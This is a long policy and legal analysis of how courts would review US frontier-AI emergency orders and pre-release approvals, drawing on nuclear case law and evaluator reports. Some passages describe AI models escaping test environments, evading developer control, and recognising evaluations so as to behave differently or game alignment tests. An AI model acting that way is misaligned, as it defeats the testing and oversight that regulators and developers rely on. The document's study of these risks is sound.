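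Courts would apply the APA's test of whether the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges would probably apply *State Farm* and *Chenery* to the written statement much as they do to the NRC's decisions. But they would have far less time, because a first final order under the FRONTIER Act would expire in three months, and the D.C. Circuit took about 23 months to decide *Beyond Nuclear*.

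If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer appears able to go to court only on limited constitutional grounds. An official who wanted only a six-week delay could get it without ever defending the reasons before a judge, and six weeks can matter a great deal to a company racing its competitors.

Defying the order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million for each day of a violation, so a single continuing violation could cost $450 million over 45 days. Willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. Since *Ex parte Young* in 1908, the Supreme Court has been wary of laws whose penalties are so heavy that nobody dares to test an order in court.

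Defenders of the FRONTIER Act have a good precedent in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining*, a 1981 case in which the Supreme Court let federal inspectors shut dangerous mines before any hearing. But a mine owner who asked for temporary relief was entitled to an answer within five days and could then go to court. The Act gives the Secretary 30 days to decide, and a judge might find that delay harder to justify, especially if a model had been in use for months without harm.

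The exception for constitutional claims is also narrow. It covers a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's position or authority, violates the Constitution. A developer who accepts the law but says that the Secretary used it to punish criticism of the government is not clearly covered and might have to wait for a final order.

### What would the judges argue about?

A developer's easiest defence might be that its model falls outside the Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations of training compute, counting later modifications. The new regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it. As companies learn to train capable models with less compute, more models could fall outside the emergency power, even if there is evidence that they are dangerous.

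The meaning of "imminent" is another likely dispute. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
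- by committing a cyberattack or the equivalent of certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster may be years away. A developer would argue that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves which reading is correct, so a Secretary would be wise to explain why the order was justified on either one.

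The bill also leaves unclear whether the Secretary may consider a model's benefits. Independent auditors must ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but section 8 mentions only the risk. In the 1987 *Union of Concerned Scientists* case, the D.C. Circuit inferred from a similar omission that the NRC could not consider cost when it decided how safe a plant had to be. The argument is weaker here because the Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to, and so could spare a risky model that hospitals depend on.

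Judges would probably defer heavily on the technical questions, as in *Baltimore Gas*. The bill gives them some help in checking that experts were involved. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, though the Under Secretary cannot veto the order. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding, a final order must also include an assessment that applies them. This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any, because the duty applies only to published methods. However, a judge might find the Secretary's conclusion harder to follow without them.

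Outsiders could do little if the Secretary declined to act. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary need not issue an order or explain why not. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts would presume they could not review that choice. The bill therefore has the same imbalance as nuclear law. Congress could reduce this imbalance by requiring the Secretary to give a short written answer to every auditor's warning.

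Section 8 would also restrict today's informal methods. No federal official, including the President, could take any action intended to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, except through an emergency order. A developer could sue over an unauthorised action. A request like the one to OpenAI might be unlawful if officials made it because of such a risk, though they could cite a less urgent concern.

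Trahan has since revised the bill and released a summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision lets states adopt stronger laws and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means that an AI trains a more powerful successor on its own. A finding about this risk would rest mostly on prediction, and courts tend to defer more to predictive findings. Unless the new category has its own definition, the Secretary would still have to explain how faster AI research could lead to the deaths or damage that the Act requires.

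### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. Developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model, and private organisations would verify the model's safety. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in November, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

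The last column of the table shows the court review that the APA would provide for these two bills unless Congress wrote special rules into them.

| | FRONTIER, provisional order | FRONTIER, final order | MONITOR or SAFE, under ordinary APA rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the government decide? | On a preliminary view, the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | MONITOR: whether to approve the model. SAFE: whether it is unacceptably dangerous |
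| Who decides? | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | MONITOR: a regulator in the Commerce Department. SAFE: Commerce Secretary |
| In writing? | Yes, the preliminary basis | Yes, the facts and principal reasons | Brief reasons for refusing an application |
| How fast? | Lapses within 45 days | Lapses after 90 days unless renewed | No fixed limit, but no unreasonable delay |
| Who may challenge it? | Nobody before a final order, apart from some constitutional claims | The developer, and perhaps others whom the order harms | Anyone whom the decision harms enough to have standing |
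| In which court? | The D.C. trial court, after a final order | The D.C. trial court, then the D.C. Circuit | A federal trial court, then an appeals court |
| By what standard? | Arbitrary and capricious | Arbitrary and capricious | Arbitrary and capricious |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may release its model unless the Secretary acts in time. MONITOR instead requires a license, so a developer cannot release its model while its application is pending. The APA lets courts compel an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, but judges have often tolerated delays of years. That remedy would be nearly useless for a model that may be out of date in six months, so a deadline in the statute would protect developers better.

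Opponents would also be able to challenge approvals, at least in theory. Judges often refuse to hear claims about risks that the whole public shares. Someone who lives a few miles from a reactor can point to a more particular risk, but a person who fears an AI model shares that fear with everyone else. If Congress wants courts to review approvals as well as refusals, it will have to say who may sue and what injury is enough.

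Under the SAFE draft, an agency that blocked a model based solely on its own evaluators' test results might owe the developer fewer formal findings, because the APA's rules for formal hearings do not cover decisions that rest solely on tests. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process". To keep that promise, the final text should give developers the test results and a chance to answer them.

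SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Express wording in the statute would help such a rule survive review, because judges are sceptical when an agency claims a large new power under a vague statute. The agency would still have to explain why it chose one growth limit over another, and it would have little past evidence to draw on.

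### Letting judges or Congress decide first

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would have judges decide first, and would let them halt a model for 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would give developers a neutral decision-maker before they had to stop. But judges would have to weigh the danger themselves, not just check an agency's reasons, and Bazelon thought in *Ethyl* that judges weighed such dangers badly. The government would also have to build a court case during an emergency.

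Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That is plausible if the government could no longer act without a court. But the government's current power depends largely on companies' cooperation, so a clear route to a binding court order might help against a developer that refused to cooperate.

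Congress could also ban a kind of AI system by statute, the approach that the name of the Ban Superintelligence Act suggests. Courts would then judge the statute rather than an agency's reasons. Someone would still have to decide whether a particular model fell under the ban, and if an agency made that decision, it would need to support it with findings, as it would any other.

### Arguments over the bills

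Supporters say voluntary promises are no longer enough. Jacobs points to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before wide release. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Obernolte has emphasised clear rules for developers and a focus on the largest ones. Written standards would also help developers in court, because a judge can more easily tell whether officials followed a published rule than whether their request was sensible.

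The industry objects mainly to the regulatory burden. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties in an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act. Safety groups have objected that the bill's protections are too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the July text for overriding state safeguards and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

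Overriding state law makes court review riskier for the public. Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If a court struck down the federal requirements but left the ban on state ones, neither the federal government nor the states could enforce safety rules on those subjects. Trahan's revision avoids most of this risk by leaving states free to go further.

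A less political difficulty is that the science may not be ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements of a proposed federal framework, including evaluations of severe risk and outside audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist. A court will not demand a perfect method, but an agency that blocks one model and clears another without a consistent test will struggle to explain why it treated them differently.

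Timing may matter more than any of these arguments. Most of the SAFE Act would take effect only after 18 months, though its emergency power would take effect almost immediately. Congress has also been slow to vote. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

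### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Courts have already had to assess the government's reasons for acting against an AI developer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The courts disagreed about the two designations.

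In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in a November note, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

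The two results can be reconciled because a retaliation claim depends on why officials acted, while review of an agency's reasons depends mainly on whether the stated risk could justify the decision. Officials can have a reasonable security argument and still be punishing a critic. The census case shows that a court reviewing an agency's reasons may also consider whether they are a pretext, but only when there is strong evidence that they are.

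A weakness in the majority's reason is that any developer that updates its models after delivery can influence them, so this ability alone does not distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. Officials needed some ground for thinking that Anthropic was more likely to misuse it. The obvious ground is that the company had tried to limit how the military used Claude, but in the California court's view, the government was retaliating against that same speech. Whether a judge upholds the designation will tend to depend on whether the judge treats the request for limits as evidence of unreliability or as protected criticism.

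The dispute is an imperfect guide to how courts would review safety regulation, because it concerned military purchasing and judges are unusually reluctant to second-guess the government on national security. A civilian regulator that blocked a model from the market would probably face closer review. The FRONTIER Act's limits on informal action would not have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon did not claim that Claude presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

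### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has powers that the American bills only propose. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union explicitly requires the Commission to give reasons for its legal acts, whereas in America that duty is often inferred from judicial review. A company can challenge a decision in the General Court within about two months and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. On complex technical questions the judges look mainly for manifest errors, but they also check whether the Commission examined all the relevant facts carefully and impartially. They can also change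 the amount of a fine themselves. Outsiders find it harder to bring a challenge than in the United States, because anyone other than the decision's addressee must usually show that it affects them directly and individually. A general fear of a dangerous model would almost certainly not be enough.

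## What would written findings for a frontier AI approval have to contain?

Suppose Congress made developers get approval before releasing a frontier model, as the MONITOR Act would. Judging from the nuclear cases, an approval would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge if the regulator made a separate finding on each danger, explained how the evidence supported it and admitted what it did not know. AI companies and outside evaluators already produce much of the material needed for such findings. But their methods are less settled than those of reactor engineers, and they keep some of the best evidence secret.

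### Safety cases

A company seeking approval would probably file a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

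Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar structure. The part on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, contains eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how the company trained these models, and its assessment of them. Each sub-claim alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

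A judge could follow this argument easily, but a regulator that adopted it would have to explain why four modest pieces of evidence add up to a strong conclusion. The strength of the conclusion depends on whether all four could be wrong for the same reason. If two tests each miss a hidden fault 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time, but that figure may rise to 20% if the same weakness defeats both tests.

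Feakins and colleagues think researchers too often write AI safety cases only to justify releasing a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it stayed in the air during tests. They also criticise a published template for giving no argument to connect its evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A regulator makes the same mistake if it lists 320 pump tests and declares the pumps safe without explaining why the results support that conclusion.

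The safety case is the company's document, like the safety analysis report that a reactor applicant files. The regulator may borrow from the safety case but has to explain why it found the argument persuasive.

### A standard that a model can fail

The NRC made the vague phrase "adequate protection" workable by writing detailed rules. Nobody has written comparable rules for frontier AI, and Feakins and colleagues consider their absence one of the biggest obstacles to useful safety cases.

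The best substitutes so far are the companies' own thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower, CB-1, if it could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

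A model can pass or fail such a test, though people will disagree about what counts as meaningful help. The larger weakness is that the company can rewrite the test. The August *Risk Report* lists, among the changes since the previous report, new thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. A regulator could change its thresholds too, but under *Fox* it would have to acknowledge the change and give good reasons.

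Congress could therefore enact a broad standard and tell the regulator to define measurable criteria by rule. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply *State Farm* to such criteria and argue that the agency must support them with evidence, apply them consistently and have a reasonable basis for concluding that a model has failed. If two models get the same results and only one gets approval, a court will expect the agency to explain why.

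### A finding for each danger

The NRC's list for an operating licence suggests what an AI regulator might have to find.

| Finding | Nuclear counterpart | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The company will release the version that the regulator reviewed | The company has substantially finished the plant as its permit describes | A record of the tested version and a comparison with the final one |
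| There is reasonable assurance that the model will not substantially help people make weapons that could kill many | Operation will not endanger the public | Tests of what the model can do and of how well its safeguards hold |
| There is reasonable assurance that the model will not escape its developer's control | Operation will not endanger the public | Tests of its behaviour, incident reports and an account of how the company trained it |
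| The safeguards will keep working after release | The company will manage ageing parts | Monitoring plans, attack tests and limits on later changes |
| The company can protect and supervise the model | The company is technically and financially qualified | Security audits, staffing and accounts |

Separate findings let a court send one back without disturbing the others. They also stop a regulator from hiding a weak conclusion about weapons behind a strong one about cybersecurity. As with reactors, the regulator could make tentative findings before an expensive training run and full findings before release.

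The first finding in the table matters because outside evaluators often test an unfinished model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, based its summary of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September observations of an early snapshot. Anthropic released the model on 9 November. A regulator that relied on such a test would need to explain why the results still applied to the released model.

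### What goes in the record

Most of the record would come from the developer. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Anthropic could then review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

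A regulator should put the evaluator's first draft in the record, along with any changes the company requested and the underlying test results. Otherwise a judge cannot tell how independent the evaluation was. The regulator should also include dissenting views from its own staff. Agencies can usually leave internal drafts out of the record, so Congress would probably have to require this.

A written dissent will sometimes help opponents in court, as officials may fear, but an agency can still win. The NRC won *Beyond Nuclear* even though its staff had described gaps in their knowledge in internal documents, because it could show years of research on those gaps. An AI regulator that recorded a dissent and answered it could defend its approval in a similar way.

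### From evidence to conclusion

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff on how they used its models. METR thought the results were weak evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people answering similar surveys had been poorly calibrated. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

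If a regulator had relied on that argument, a challenger could have cited *State Farm* because the regulator would have ignored an important aspect of the problem, even if its conclusion was correct.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, shows why each question needs its own answer. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If crossing a threshold triggers new duties, a regulator that finds the overall risk low must still decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

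### A biological-weapons finding that would fail

Imagine that a regulator approves a model in December 2026 with this explanation:

> In a randomised trial, AI gave novices no significant advantage in laboratory work relevant to making a virus. We therefore find that this model presents a low risk of helping anyone make a biological weapon.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in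 the internet group.

The first problem is the age of the models. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and a few newer ones became available in the study's last weeks. A regulator that treats those results as proof about a model released 16 months later repeats the NRC's mistake in *New York v. NRC*, where the agency cited harmless past leaks as evidence that future leaks would be harmless. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

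The trial also could not rule out a large effect, even for the older models. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but few people succeeded in either group. As a result, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, meaning AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

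Some results did favor the AI group, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range again included no effect.

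The regulator's position is even weaker if the developer itself thinks the model is dangerous without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached CB-1. It does not treat it as having reached CB-2, partly because several weaknesses found in Mythos 5.1 remained. If a document like this is in the record, a finding that the model cannot help goes against the evidence. The regulator then has to rely on the safeguards, and the trial provides no evidence that they work because its models ran without safety filters.

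A court might accept limited evidence if the regulator had discussed its limits, as the Federal Communications Commission did in *Prometheus*. The record should still include the trial, which suggests that high scores on biology benchmarks can exaggerate how much a model helps someone working in a laboratory. A regulator should consider the trial before blocking a model on benchmark scores alone.

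### A finding that could survive

The draft below uses invented figures and assumes that the regulator has already made a rule limiting how much a model may help people with basic laboratory training, and explained why it chose that limit.

> Our rule allows release only if a model, with its safeguards on, raises success on our test tasks by no more than 50% compared with the internet alone. Without safeguards, this model could give substantial help with known weapons, so we rely on the safeguards. We do not rely on the 2025 trial of novices, which tested older models without safeguards and was too small to rule out a doubling of success. In our own trial, 62 of 200 people using the model completed the tasks, against 60 of 200 using only the internet. That is an increase of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from -23% to +39%. The trial used an earlier version, but the final version has the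 same safeguards and performed almost identically on our 30 biology tests, so we find that the results apply to it. Outside specialists spent 1,200 hours trying to defeat the safeguards and found two methods, both of which the company blocked. One of our scientists objects that criminals will have more time, and we agree that other methods may exist. The company must report any new method within 24 hours and disable the affected features until it has fixed the problem. This approval lapses after six months, or immediately if the company loosens its biology safeguards without our consent. On these conditions, we find reasonable assurance that the model will not substantially help people with basic training make a biological weapon. We consider experts in a separate finding.

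A judge could trace each step here, including why the regulator set the published trial aside and how it answered its own scientist. The 50% limit is a policy choice that a court would probably leave to the regulator.

An opponent would do best to attack the last step. Success on test tasks is only a stand-in for the ability to make a weapon, so the regulator would have to explain the connection in its reasons for the rule. The confidence interval also comes fairly close to the limit. With half as many people in the trial and the same success rates, the interval would have reached about 57%, and the model would not have met the limit with the same confidence. But large trials are slow, and a company may have a newer model ready by the time one ends.

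### No known margin

The NRC's margin in *Beyond Nuclear* was so wide that the agency could have been badly wrong about ageing parts and still right that accident risk was small. No AI regulator could show a similar margin, because there is no accepted way to calculate the yearly probability that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues expect many of safety engineers' quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI.

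Multiplying probability by harm, as *New York v. NRC* requires for environmental studies, is also difficult when the possible harm is human extinction. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of extinction seems infinite, in which case even a negligible chance of it would outweigh every benefit. British safety regulators avoid this problem by requiring companies to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. An American regulator would need clear authority from Congress to do this, because a court might read a statute that mentions only safety as forbidding the regulator to consider cost.

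Without a calculated margin, the regulator can still describe the main ways it might be wrong and say which of them would change its decision. *Baltimore Gas* suggests that judges would defer to such an honest account. In that case, though, the NRC's staff had separately estimated that even a failed waste repository would do little damage. A regulator considering whether a model might escape human control may have no such reassurance.

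### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a cooling pump, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It might act more safely than usual or conceal an ability. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to game them.

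A safety finding can be much weaker if the model recognised that it was being tested. Suppose a model behaves safely in all of 1,000 tests. If it behaves the same way in normal use as in tests, the regulator can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. If it recognised 900 of the tests and behaved well because of that, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3%. If it recognised all of them, the results provide almost no evidence about normal use.

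A regulator should report how often the model showed signs of recognising a test, and whether leaving out those tests changes the conclusion. This will not catch a model that recognises a test without showing it. Incident reports and evidence from real use help, but neither exists for a model that nobody has used yet.

One way to check the finding is to set aside every test of the model's behaviour and look at the remaining evidence. If the regulator also relied on restricted access, monitoring and the developer's ability to shut the model down, it still has an argument. If it relied only on the tests, it has assumed that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. It is now well known that this may be false, so a court could easily find that an approval that did not mention the risk had ignored an important aspect of the problem.

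### Conditions and reopening

Software safeguards can change much faster than the concrete around a reactor. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with biology safeguards deliberately set to block too much. By 7 August it had cut the number of blocks by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The change was meant to stop the model from refusing harmless questions, and virology and toxicology remained blocked, so it may have added little risk. But a finding based on the June safeguards would not have covered those in place in August.

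The regulator should put such limits in the approval itself. The opponents of Diablo Canyon lost their claim to a hearing because the plant's licence had never required the company to remove the test capsule they were worried about. An AI approval could name the safeguards it depends on and list the events that would reopen it, such as the discovery of a new way around those safeguards, a serious incident, or a study showing that the model is more capable than the regulator thought.

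Listing these events is not enough if the regulator ignores one when it happens. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, outsiders usually cannot get a court to review a failure to act. An approval that lapses unless the regulator renews it would avoid much of this problem, because a renewal is a new decision with new reasons. The FRONTIER Act similarly puts time limits on restrictions. Its emergency orders expire, and according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, each order must also state the conditions under which the Secretary will lift it.

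### Releases faster than lawsuits

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that pair of models on 9 June. Version 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced version 5.2 on 9 November, an average of one new version about every 11 weeks. *Beyond Nuclear* took about 23 months, in which a company releasing models at that pace would put out about nine more versions. Judges can still decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and always ends before a lawsuit can finish, but the ruling would come too late for the model in question.

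Generic findings would help, as they do for reactors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early example, in which Anthropic argued that its assessment of two Claude models also covered future models within a stated scope. A regulator could similarly find that any model with certain safeguards and test scores below a certain level was safe enough. Opponents could challenge that finding once, and the regulator would then only have to show that each new model fell within its scope. Companies would have a strong incentive to keep their scores just below the limit, so the regulator would have to set the limit cautiously.

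General rules take time too. Mark and Scher list up to 90 days for White House review of a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for comments and up to another 90 days for review of the final version. That is as much as 240 days, not counting drafting. Getting permission to collect information from companies can take even longer. Mark and Scher give a total of up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268, apparently because their total omits the last 60-day review.

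They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this. There is a good case for exempting it from White House review and information requests, which do little to help a court. The case is weaker for public comments, because critics often point out mistakes that would otherwise first come up in a lawsuit. Congress could instead let the regulator update its tests immediately and take comments afterwards.

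### Evidence that nobody can publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard it would be to write a public finding about a company's secrets. Anthropic gave METR wide access to internal data but kept the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. It also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

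Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A regulator should do at least as much, but a court would also need the sealed version. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. A judge reading such evidence alone would see mainly the regulator's interpretation, so the argument for letting a security-cleared opposing expert read the file is even stronger here than it was at Diablo Canyon.

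The public version also has to convey the same degree of confidence as the sealed one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

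The public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to the threshold. If a regulator left this out, outsiders could not judge whether a challenge was worth bringing. The regulator should publish its estimate and the range around it, even if it must withhold the data. Competitors would learn very little about building a better model from an estimate of 1.97.

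Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, and that giving evaluators deep access is the best alternative to publishing it. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and notice if an evaluator is incompetent or too friendly to the company. For a regulator's findings, her argument is persuasive where disclosure would mainly embarrass a company, but less persuasive where it would help other developers build dangerous systems faster, which is itself a safety risk.

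The evaluator's access matters as much as what it publishes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and discussed the redactions in its review. For the February report on automated research, METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence it had relied on. A regulator could require the evaluator to review such omissions every time.

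### Would the findings become a formality?

If judges defer on every technical question, a regulator might learn to recite the right phrases and approve whatever it likes. Feakins and colleagues call the equivalent in safety engineering "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms a decision already made. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the more basic concern that safety cases may not suit a technology that changes so fast.

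The nuclear record gives some reason for optimism. Although courts defer to the NRC, it lost in court on fuel-pool leaks and then had to do an analysis it had avoided. But courts can catch a missing argument much more easily than a bad one. Cotra complains that companies' current safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and a regulator could write equally vague findings. Requiring specific numbers would make it harder for the findings to be a mere formality. If a regulator writes that a model raises success by no more than 50%, anyone who runs a better trial can show that the finding was wrong.

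*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) offers another possible answer, though it concerns agencies that use AI to make their own decisions. Courts would defer to decisions that technically expert auditors had checked and be more sceptical of the rest. If courts reviewed AI approvals this way, regulators would have a reason to bring in independent evaluators. This would work only if the auditors had clear criteria and courts recognised that an auditor is not fully independent if the company pays it or can edit its findings.

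### Would they become a weapon for delay?

A long list of required findings also gives lawyers more to attack and takes the regulator longer to write. If a model needs approval before release, every extra finding delays the developer, and a cautious regulator could block a harmless model by never finishing its analysis. If the model may be sold unless the regulator stops it, every extra finding helps the developer, who can keep selling the model and exposing the public to its risks while officials write.

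Congress could reduce both problems by requiring less detailed findings for an emergency order than for an approval. The regulator could then stop a dangerous release with a short order based on a preliminary view, and issue full findings within weeks. For ordinary approvals, Congress could set a deadline and require the regulator to give reasons for missing it.

Courts already have ways to limit tactical delay. They can leave a decision in force while the regulator fixes one finding, and they ignore mistakes that would not have changed the result. They also refuse to consider arguments raised too late. In *Beyond Nuclear*, the challengers claimed in their reply brief that the NRC had treated climate change inconsistently, and Garcia declined to consider the point because they had left it out of their opening brief.

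These limits would not help much against a developer with good lawyers and a strong reason to stall, since even a weak lawsuit can take months. Congress would do better to keep the list of findings short and leave the details to the regulator's rules. A regulator that had to make fifty findings instead of five would probably copy most of them from the previous approval rather than support each one properly.
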